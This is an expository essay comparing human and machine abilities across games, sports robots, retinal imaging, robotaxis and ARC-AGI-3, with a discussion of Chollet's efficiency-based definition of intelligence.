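OpenAI Five also selected its targets directly instead of aiming a mouse. It typically had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, and it always carried out its choice exactly. Canaan and colleagues quote an article on the website Motherboard that called these advantages "basically cheating". The article compared the system to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy", and noted that tournaments have disqualified people for using mice programmed with sequences of commands.

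The five programs on the team were copies of one network and received nearly identical numbers, so although they didn't send one another messages, they probably judged most fights in much the same way. Human teammates may be looking at five different parts of the map, and they have to tell one another what they see.

The programs had a nominal reaction time of 200 milliseconds, but the final system averaged 217. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for a typical person because they found no reliable figures for Dota professionals.

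A figure like 250 milliseconds for human reaction time usually comes from a test in which a person waits for one signal and has one button to press. People take longer when several things might happen and each calls for a different response. To interrupt an enemy's spell, a human player has to notice it among all the other effects on the screen, recognize it, choose a response and aim. OpenAI Five's reaction time did not vary with the situation, which may be why Mike Cook thought that some of its interruptions looked impossible for people.

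*When Are We Done with Games?* (2019) proposed judging the fairness of contests between humans and programs only by what each side can perceive and how it can act, not by how it thinks. It concluded that programs had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because they had beaten top professionals only in restricted versions of the games and in limited forms of competition.

More information and finer controls only help a player who can use them. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes programs that learned to play capture the flag in a video game, and that perceived and aimed more precisely than humans despite receiving less information. The humans had sharper pictures, less delay and finer controls. But the game showed them 60 pictures a second, far more than a person can respond to, and their hands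 were not precise enough to take full advantage of the controls.

### What a photograph of the eye reveals

Retinal photographs are a clearer case of extracting more information, because doctors and programs can look at the same pictures. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes neural networks that learned from 1,779,020 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photographs came from 284,335 patients and were taken with several makes of ordinary clinic camera. Poplin and colleagues tested how well the networks could predict facts about 12,026 other patients in UK Biobank, a large British health study, from their photographs alone.

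| Trait | Networks | Without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age (average error) | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error) | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index (average error) | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The last column shows the result of tossing a coin for the first two traits and of guessing the average for the others. For a man and a woman picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the network rates the man's photograph as the more likely of the two to show a man's eye.

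A network's AUC can be higher than the share of cases it gets right. A network by Korot and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* is therefore mistaken in citing the other network's AUC of 0.97 as being right 97% of the time.

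The networks predicted some traits much better than others. Their estimates of body mass index were little better than guessing the average for everyone. They predicted heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events over the next five years about as well as a standard risk calculator (an AUC of 0.70 against 0.72), but the test included only 150 such events. Age prediction has since improved. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* reports an average error of 2.85 years.

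Eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from such a photograph any better than by guessing, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Yet the network had no source of information that the doctors lacked. Let T be the patient's sex, P the photograph and G a guess that a program calculates from the photograph alone. Information theory guarantees that

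I(T; G) ≤ I(T; P)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, no calculation can get more out of a picture than is in it. Photographs of men's and women's retinas must therefore differ in some way that anyone with the picture could in principle detect.

Researchers have found some of the differences between men's and women's eyes. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical formula that predicts sex from measurements such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colours around it. Women's discs were more oval than men's, for example, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. The formula reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults.

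Poplin and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image mattered most to a prediction. The maps mainly highlighted the optic disc for sex, and the blood vessels for age, smoking and blood pressure. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks, so the best networks may have relied on other features.

The doctors probably did worse because they lacked practice. As with the chimpanzee Ayumu and the numerals, only one side had trained for the task. Doctors have no reason to guess a patient's sex from the retina, because they have met the patient or can read the file. The network's training data included the right answer for every picture. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each photograph could look at all 1,779,020 of them in about two and a half working years. Presumably nobody has tried, so we don't know whether a doctor with that much practice would match the network.

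Better instruments can also improve a machine's predictions. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict sex and age from ordinary retinal photographs and from optical coherence tomography, a scan that uses light to record the layers beneath the retina's surface. For sex, the AUC was 0.80 with photographs, 0.84 with single cross-sections and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans. For age, the average error fell from 6.3 years with photographs to 4.5 with three-dimensional scans. They had fewer three-dimensional scans than photographs, so the improvement probably came from the richer input.

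Their result for photographs, 0.80, is also far below Poplin and colleagues' 0.97. They had fewer than a tenth as many pictures, and their patients were a mixed clinical group. Korot and colleagues' network also did worse on photographs from an outside source, dropping from 86.5% to 78.6% correct. What a network can extract from a picture depends a good deal on how closely the picture resembles those it was trained on.

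### Sensing, reacting and acting in physical sports

In a physical contest, a machine has to sense what is happening, react in time and make the right movement, and it can have an advantage at any of these stages. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that beat three human champions. *Inside Project Ace* (Sony AI, 2026) describes Ace, a table tennis robot that has since beaten professional players.

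| | Swift | Human pilots | Ace | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 30 pictures a second and a motion sensor | 120 pictures a second | Nine cameras and three sensors that detect changes | Two eyes |
| Delay before acting | 40 ms | 220 ms | 20 ms | 230 ms |
| Action | Drone of the same weight, shape and power | The same | Racket speed of up to 22 m/s | Racket speed of about 20 m/s in a smash |

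Drone pilots stand beside the track and wear headsets that show video from the drone's camera. They can't feel the drone accelerate or turn, whereas Swift measures both with its motion sensor, but they get four times as many pictures a second as Swift does. Swift sends its drone the same kinds of command as the pilots do, so its only clear advantages are the motion sensor and a faster response. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about six metres in the 220 milliseconds a pilot takes to respond, and about one metre in the 40 milliseconds Swift takes.

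Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise on it. Swift won 15 of the 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. On average, Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots, so its quick start accounts for only about a quarter of that lead.

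Swift gained much of the rest in tight turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it had learned to plan further ahead, since pilots think at most one gate ahead. In the hardest manoeuvre, a descending half-loop through two gates, the pilots were faster than Swift at the beginning and the end but slower overall. If so, part of Swift's advantage came from its training in simulation rather than from its senses or reactions. But a pilot who responds late also has to leave more room for error in a tight turn, and the race results aren't enough to separate these two effects.

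Swift received no information about its opponent, which was a serious gap in its input. Of its ten losses, four followed collisions with the other drone, four followed collisions with a gate, and in only two was Swift slower. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flew as fast as it could.

Some earlier drones had rivalled expert pilots, but they relied on cameras around the room that tracked their position almost perfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues call that comparison unfair, because human pilots see only what the drone's own camera shows. Recent drones fly without external cameras, and *MonoRace* (2026) describes one that navigates with a single camera. The drone, from a team at Delft University of Technology, won a competition for autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and also beat three human champions in a knockout contest.

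Drones have not won every race since. In *On Your Own* (2025), researchers at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi compared their own drone with a human pilot, who was faster, at 5.04 seconds to the drone's 5.60.

### A table tennis robot that beats professionals

Ace has a much larger sensing advantage over humans than Swift does. Its cameras locate the ball 200 times a second to within millimetres, and its other sensors measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ball often takes less than a quarter of a second to travel between players. Someone who needs 230 milliseconds to react has almost no time left to move, so must guess where a fast shot will go from the way the opponent hits it. Ace uses less than a tenth of the time to react and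 can spend the rest moving.

In April 2025 Ace already reacted about eleven times as fast as elite players, but that was not enough to beat professionals. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that it won three of five matches against elite amateurs and university players but lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony then trained larger networks on the kinds of shots that professionals play and rewarded them for moving early to where the ball would arrive. It also improved the simulation, fitted stronger motors and cut the time needed to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

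According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace then beat seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. (Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine, apparently because one player came twice.) Sony AI says the improvement came mostly from retraining, but it changed the training, motors and sensors at the same time, so the matches don't show how much each contributed.

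Ace's arm is not much faster than a human's. Mukai and colleagues measured skilled players and designed the robot to match them, with a racket speed of 20 metres a second and a full swing every 0.8 seconds. Players in a Japanese professional league hit the ball about once a second in match rallies, and sometimes after only 0.67 seconds.

Mukai and colleagues also designed for precision, aiming for errors of less than four millimetres in the racket's position and about a sixth of a degree in its angle. On a shot from two metres behind the net, a larger error in the angle could move the landing point by more than ten centimetres. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, said that in a steady rally "the robot doesn't make any mistakes at all".

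Ace still can't produce as much spin as the professionals at their best. Its results also suggest that it struggles against powerful players. It won at least 75% of its matches against each of the four women, including Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world. Against the four men, it won 0%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Each percentage comes from only a few matches, and five of the nine sessions had no outside umpire. Hirano thought that Ace might rank in the top ten among women but only around fiftieth among men, because men could break through its defence with stronger serves and harder shots.

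Ace beat professionals without much of a game plan. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, divides the game into skill (how to hit the ball), tactics (where and how hard to hit it in a rally) and strategy (how to plan a match). He says that Ace has mostly learned skill, and that its tactics and strategy could still improve. In the 2026 matches, a single network could aim left, right or down the middle with any of three kinds of spin, and Ace varied these nine kinds of shot to be less predictable.

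The robot also gives its opponents less information than a person would. Hirano said she usually guesses what an opponent expects and notices when they are discouraged, but couldn't do either with Ace. She also found its shots hard to predict because it moves into position quickly, stops and only then hits the ball. So a machine can gain an input advantage by giving its opponent less information, even if its own sensors are no better.

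### Unfair in a game, useful on the road

If one side sees more or acts more precisely, a contest of wits no longer shows who makes better decisions. Canaan and colleagues describe a proposal by Stone and others to preserve "the essence of the game" in soccer matches between people and robots. The robots should not run much faster than people and should communicate only by sounds that people could hear.

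Outside a contest, there is usually no reason to give up such an advantage. A hospital, for example, would not use a blurrier scanner to be fair to its doctors. When critics complained that AlphaStar could control many units at once, one commentator replied that a program meant to help solve real problems should use whatever advantages it has.

Robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, use cameras, radar and laser scanners to monitor the road in every direction at once. A human driver can look only one way at a time and may be tired, drunk or reading a message. A driver who looks at a phone receives almost no information from the road, so some of what people call inattention is a loss of input. Tiredness can also slow down a driver who is watching the road, and like nerves at the chessboard, it fits none of the five routes.

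In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million.

The difference varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Austin was an exception to the overall result, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

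Waymo's own figures, from September 2026, cover far more driving. The company says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). It calls this an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these numbers imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. For serious crashes, the company puts the reduction at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans*, 2026).

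The reductions of 68%, 82% and 95% differ because they refer to different kinds of crash. But each depends on an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same roads. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for self-driving cars than for human drivers. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes them look safer than they are. Even 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three over that distance.

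The crash rates also don't show why Waymo's cars do better. In 2022 the company simulated real fatal crashes with an imaginary driver who was never impaired and never looked away. This driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. If the simulations are realistic, constant attention accounts for most of the benefit, and better sensors, faster reactions and better driving account for the rest. Because the crash rates compare Waymo with average drivers, they don't show that it would beat a sober, alert expert, though most people don't always drive that well.

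### Where human senses still lead

People cope better than many machines when conditions change. Swift's vision system could fail if the track looked different than it had in training, for example because the lighting had changed, while human pilots adjusted easily. Pilots can also hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works, which Swift had not learned to do. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that training in more varied conditions could reduce the vision problem. But even general-purpose models with very broad training make visual mistakes that few people would.

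Touch is another human strength. A person can reach into a bag and find a key among coins without looking, using thousands of nerve endings in the hand that respond to pressure, stretching and vibration. Most robots have far fewer touch sensors, and some have none. Neither Swift nor Ace needs such a sense of touch, because a drone should avoid contact with anything and a racket touches the ball only for an instant.

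Human senses also work almost anywhere. Hirano can play in an unfamiliar sports hall with a borrowed racket, whereas Ace needs a prepared table with rails beside it for its arm, its own cameras and an automatic ball feeder.

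## Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Ace usually beats Hirano at table tennis, but Hirano could probably learn to play passable badminton in a few weeks. Before Ace could play badminton, Sony's engineers would have to simulate the game and train the networks again. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) proposed measuring this ability to pick up new skills instead of skill itself.

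### Why skill alone proves little

His argument has four steps:

1. How well a system does a task depends on its prior knowledge, its experience and its power to generalize (to do well in situations that differ from those it learned from).
2. Developers can give a system as much prior knowledge and experience as they can pay for.
3. With enough of either, a system can become very good at a task while hardly generalizing at all.
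4. Great skill at a task therefore doesn't show that a system can generalize, which is what Chollet thinks general intelligence consists of.

Chollet gives Deep Blue as an example of a program whose builders supplied its knowledge of chess. An engineer could similarly solve a puzzle from an intelligence test and write a program that carries out the solution. The program would solve that puzzle every time, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

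To show how far experience alone can go, Chollet imagined a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with the right action. In a new situation, the program copies the action from the most similar stored one. More data makes it play better but doesn't make it better at handling something truly new. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar, and pointed to OpenAI Five's repeated losses to players who weren't champions.

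The word "unlimited" matters here, because no real program could store enough chess positions to play well by copying. Ruoss and colleagues' network solved thousands of puzzles whose positions were not in its training data, so such networks do generalize within their game. Chollet's conclusion still holds, because their skill doesn't carry over to other games.

The argument could also explain why people credit a grandmaster with intelligence but not a chess program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have let them learn many other things. We can infer a person's intelligence from their skill because we know roughly how they acquired it. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet replies that the intelligence involved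 belonged to the researchers who built the program.

### Efficiency as a formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

He measures all three quantities by the lengths of computer programs. For each task, he takes the shortest program that does it well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system's initial state already accounts for. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while practising. Irrelevant information does not count, and repetition counts only while the learner still needs it. If one learner absorbs everything in ten steps and another needs a hundred, the formula counts ten steps for the first and a hundred for the second.

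Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test departs from the practice. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. During practice, a learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". The rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A learner who had kept both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. If the simplest rule from practice had also passed the test, the difficulty would have been zero.

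Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needed 100 arbitrary units of prior knowledge and experience combined, and the second needed 20. The first scores 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025. By this measure, the second is five times as intelligent, although they would score the same on a test of skill.

The full formula also weights each task by the skill reached and by how much we value it, and it gives a lower score to learners that succeed only some of the time. A chess tablebase plays perfectly but scores zero, because it starts with the answers and has nothing left to generalize.

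Measuring a system's efficiency requires choosing a range of tasks, because no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people. For a fair comparison, he would use only tasks that rely on the knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, other agents, small numbers and simple geometry.

### Is efficiency the right thing to measure?

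Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. It requires the length of the shortest program for a task, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find this length. For a large language model, one would also need to know how much of its training text is relevant to the task. Chollet intends his definition as a guide for research and for building tests, not as the "one true" definition of intelligence.

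The formula also ignores computation. With unlimited time, a very short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. Chollet measures programs by their length, not their running time, so anyone who knows the rules of chess and how to search already has nearly all of the shortest solution. Taken literally, the formula implies that such a player has almost nothing left to learn. Chollet suggests that other researchers could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. Without such a term, the formula does not penalize a machine for relying on heavy computation, as Deep Blue did.

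Other researchers define intelligence by results. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into one, which Chollet quotes: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg-Hutter score, with its extra weight for simpler tasks, is their formal version:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where V is how well the agent does in one environment and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent that learns quickly gains from this, because it starts doing well sooner. But the agent pays nothing for whatever it knew at the start. If two agents do equally well everywhere, they get equal scores, even if one of them arrived with a library and the other with nothing.

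It is reasonable to judge a machine by its results. A patient wants the right diagnosis and has no reason to mind that the machine needed a million X-rays to learn. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people only want a system to do a task exactly as specified. He disagrees when the system must handle situations its makers did not foresee. How efficiently it learns then affects its future results.

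Efficiency may also be only one sign of intelligence among several. Suppose a mathematician masters a new branch of algebra in a week and a bright student takes a year. The mathematician starts with far more relevant knowledge, so the student could easily score higher under Chollet's formula. That seems right if the question is who has more talent. But most people would also count the skill and knowledge the mathematician has built over thirty years as part of her intelligence. Psychologists have long distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated skill and knowledge. Chollet's definition deliberately leaves out crystallized intelligence.

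### From grids to games

Chollet concluded that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. His 2019 paper introduced such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

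Developers found ways around this. The winners of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-made operations. Later, language models made another method possible. A model can generate new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor. (Chollet, who wrote the definition and designed the test, co-founded the foundation.) As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly reasoned that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor its colour code.

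ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and each game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning.

The designers tried to keep out anything that a player could have learned elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable objects such as keys and flowers, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million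 steps, and rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are for the annual competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less on them.

### Counting actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs to finish each level of a game it has never seen. For each level,

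score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more because they combine skills learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, which has little effect on its score because succeeding at that point would earn only 4%.

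The human standard has changed once. At launch, it was the second-best human player on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. By April, ARC Prize had replaced this with the median player and raised the limit to 115%, so that a machine could make up for one poor level with better ones. ARC Prize says that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores. (The paper's formula squares the ratio after limiting it to 1.15, which would allow 132% for a level. The difference can't matter much, because no game as a whole can score more than 100%.)

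The claim that "humans score 100%" is easy to misread because the median covers only the people who finished the level. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of them finished it. In the data it published for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. So a typical person who walked into the testing centre would have scored well below 100%, and probably lower still on the private games.

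### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

The four leading models that ARC Prize tested when it launched ARC-AGI-3 scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. Those that followed in the spring did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why, using 160 of their games. The models often noticed what a key did, such as rotating an object, without working out what the rotation was for. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense there. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and did not recover.

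The table shows the official scores over the year. The provider's harness preserves a model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| When | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | — |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
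| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The scores from July onwards all came after the standard changed, but that change was far too small to explain the rise since March.

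Constantin points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played in different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement for less than two months. Sol would also have scored higher with more help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history roughly tripled its scores. Sol then finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first.

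Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 99% as early as July, but on the public games. Their harness has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They played every game with one model, used a stronger model to replay those that scored below 80, and kept the better result. ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because developers can prepare for those games. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

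At the maximum effort setting in the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win. OpenAI Five had practised tens of thousands of times as much as the professionals it beat, whereas Astra beat people at games that were new to both, with about half as much practice in the game itself.

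### Which advantages the test removed

ARC-AGI-3 closes some of the five routes much more tightly than others.

| Route | What the test does about it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Uses new games and counts every action | Everything learned before the test |
| Memory | Keeps the games private and avoids familiar symbols | Knowledge of other games; better recall of earlier moves |
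| Computation | Makes blind trial and error expensive | Any amount of thinking between moves |
| Input | Shows both sides the same grid | People see colours, while models can receive numbers |
| Output | Waits for each move and offers a few simple actions | Very little |

So Astra's practice within each game was at or below the human level, but the test didn't limit its earlier training. The two learners with 100 and 20 units could both have used 15 units in the game, with the first bringing 85 units of relevant knowledge and the second bringing five. They would get the same score on ARC-AGI-3, which counts only what happens in the game, but Chollet's formula would rate the second learner five times as high as the first.

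Astra may be more like the learner with 85 units. ARC Prize warned in its April paper that developers could train a model on many artificial games resembling its own, and said it would try to discount scores gained this way. Anyone could study the public games from March onwards. We can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of such games, but if it did, the private games would have been less new to Astra than to the people in the testing centre.

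But a great deal of general training was not enough. GPT-5.5 had also learned from an enormous amount of text, and its knowledge of other games often misled it. Whatever OpenAI changed, Astra used its knowledge much better. It described each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions it planned to take in what order. In a further test, with a harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict how the patrols would move. Chollet's scheme defines an intelligent system as one that produces programs like these, which themselves have only skill. His human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results of this test as the combined performance of the model and its software.

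Memory accounts for much of the difference between the two harnesses, but it is hard to say which harness is fairer to people. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, while a model in the standard harness loses its reasoning after every move unless it writes it down. The provider's harness mostly gives Astra a kind of memory that people already have, but it may give Astra a better memory than theirs, since a person's memory of the first level has usually faded by the sixth.

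The test counts only moves in the game as actions, so a model can consider a thousand plans before it presses a key without penalty. Astra still scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but it probably didn't do less processing overall than at maximum effort, since that run cost $23,457 and the maximum-effort run cost $17,332. Even the cheaper run cost about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games, some 25 times what ARC Prize paid a person for an attempt.

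Systems can also do well while running on much smaller machines. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs without internet access. Frieder reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card, using an open model compressed to fit. But the people who built these systems knew what kind of game was coming and designed the software for it, which in Chollet's terms means they added prior knowledge. ARC Prize therefore keeps such results separate from its official scores for general-purpose models.

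### How ARC Prize and Gary Marcus read the result

In April, ARC Prize had defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on games that a system sees for the first time. By that definition, Astra beat the test in the provider's harness but not in the standard one. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The test's games have fixed rules, a clear end and a narrow format, and most of what people learn to do has none of these. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, which is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

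The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, reached a similar verdict on the day Astra came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that it looked like a genuine advance but denied that it proved AGI. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI could yet judge because so little was known about how the system works. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He called his assessment very tentative.

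Later evidence fits his forecast so far. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. But that is a tougher comparison than ARC Prize's, because Epoch's employees are specialists who know their work, while the people in the testing centre were seeing each game for the first time.

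## How to find out which route produced a result

It would take an experiment to find out how much earlier training contributed to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, such as training the same model without any similar games and testing it again. Only OpenAI could do that with Astra, but researchers have run four kinds of experiment on other systems. They cut one of a machine's resources to the human level, make small changes to the task, search for an opponent or input that the machine handles badly, or measure how its performance changes with more training, data or thinking time.

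### Giving AlphaStar a camera

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar is a well-documented case of cutting resources. StarCraft players gather materials, build an army and try to destroy their opponent's buildings in real time. In December 2018, AlphaStar could still see the whole visible map at once. It beat each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0, although Wünsch was not playing his usual "race", one of the game's three types of army.

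The prototype that had to move a camera then lost its live game to Komincz, but other things had also changed. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it had trained for only seven days, while the training behind the earlier wins against Komincz ran for 14. Komincz had also had several weeks to think about his five losses.

In a better, internal comparison, DeepMind trained two new programs for seven days each, one that saw the whole map and one that used a camera. They reached almost the same rating. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its view of the map, faster reactions or faster clicking.

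This comparison varied only the view, so it can't settle the question of speed. DeepMind's other evidence was that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute against Komincz's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But averages hide short bursts, and DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's effective rate in bursts was sometimes higher than either player's. The finding about the view may not hold in games against people either, because the ratings came from an internal leaderboard. A human opponent can deliberately attack in several places at once. Wünsch later said that when he did this, the camera version "doesn't always catch everything at the same time".

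*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the final version of AlphaStar, which had stricter limits. It saw the game through the in-game camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. Its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it saw something, and it looked at the game only every 370 milliseconds on average. It played under anonymous accounts on the public server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

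| Version | View | Training | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Whole map | Up to 14 days | One race, one map | Won 10 of 10 games against two professionals |
| Camera prototype | Camera | 7 days | One race, one map | Lost its one game against Komincz |
| Final version | Camera, with stricter action limits | 44 days | Three races, four maps | Rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players |

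The final version's best rating was 6,275. Vinyals and colleagues calculated Wünsch's rating as 6,334, and by their formula AlphaStar would win about 46% of games against a player with that rating. So with roughly human limits, it was about as good as a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0. The earlier version's view or speed may have helped it, but we can't tell from these results how much of the difference came from the limits, because other things changed too. DeepMind had tripled the training time, which should have made AlphaStar stronger, and added races and maps, which made its task harder. Wünsch had also played the 5–0 match with an unfamiliar race.

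The final version shows that a program can reach the top league without seeing the whole map at once. It doesn't show whether the December program would have won without that view, since a program that trains with a camera can learn other ways to win. Taking the whole-map view away from a finished program would show how much that program relied on it, but the test might be too harsh because the program would have had no chance to learn to play without it.

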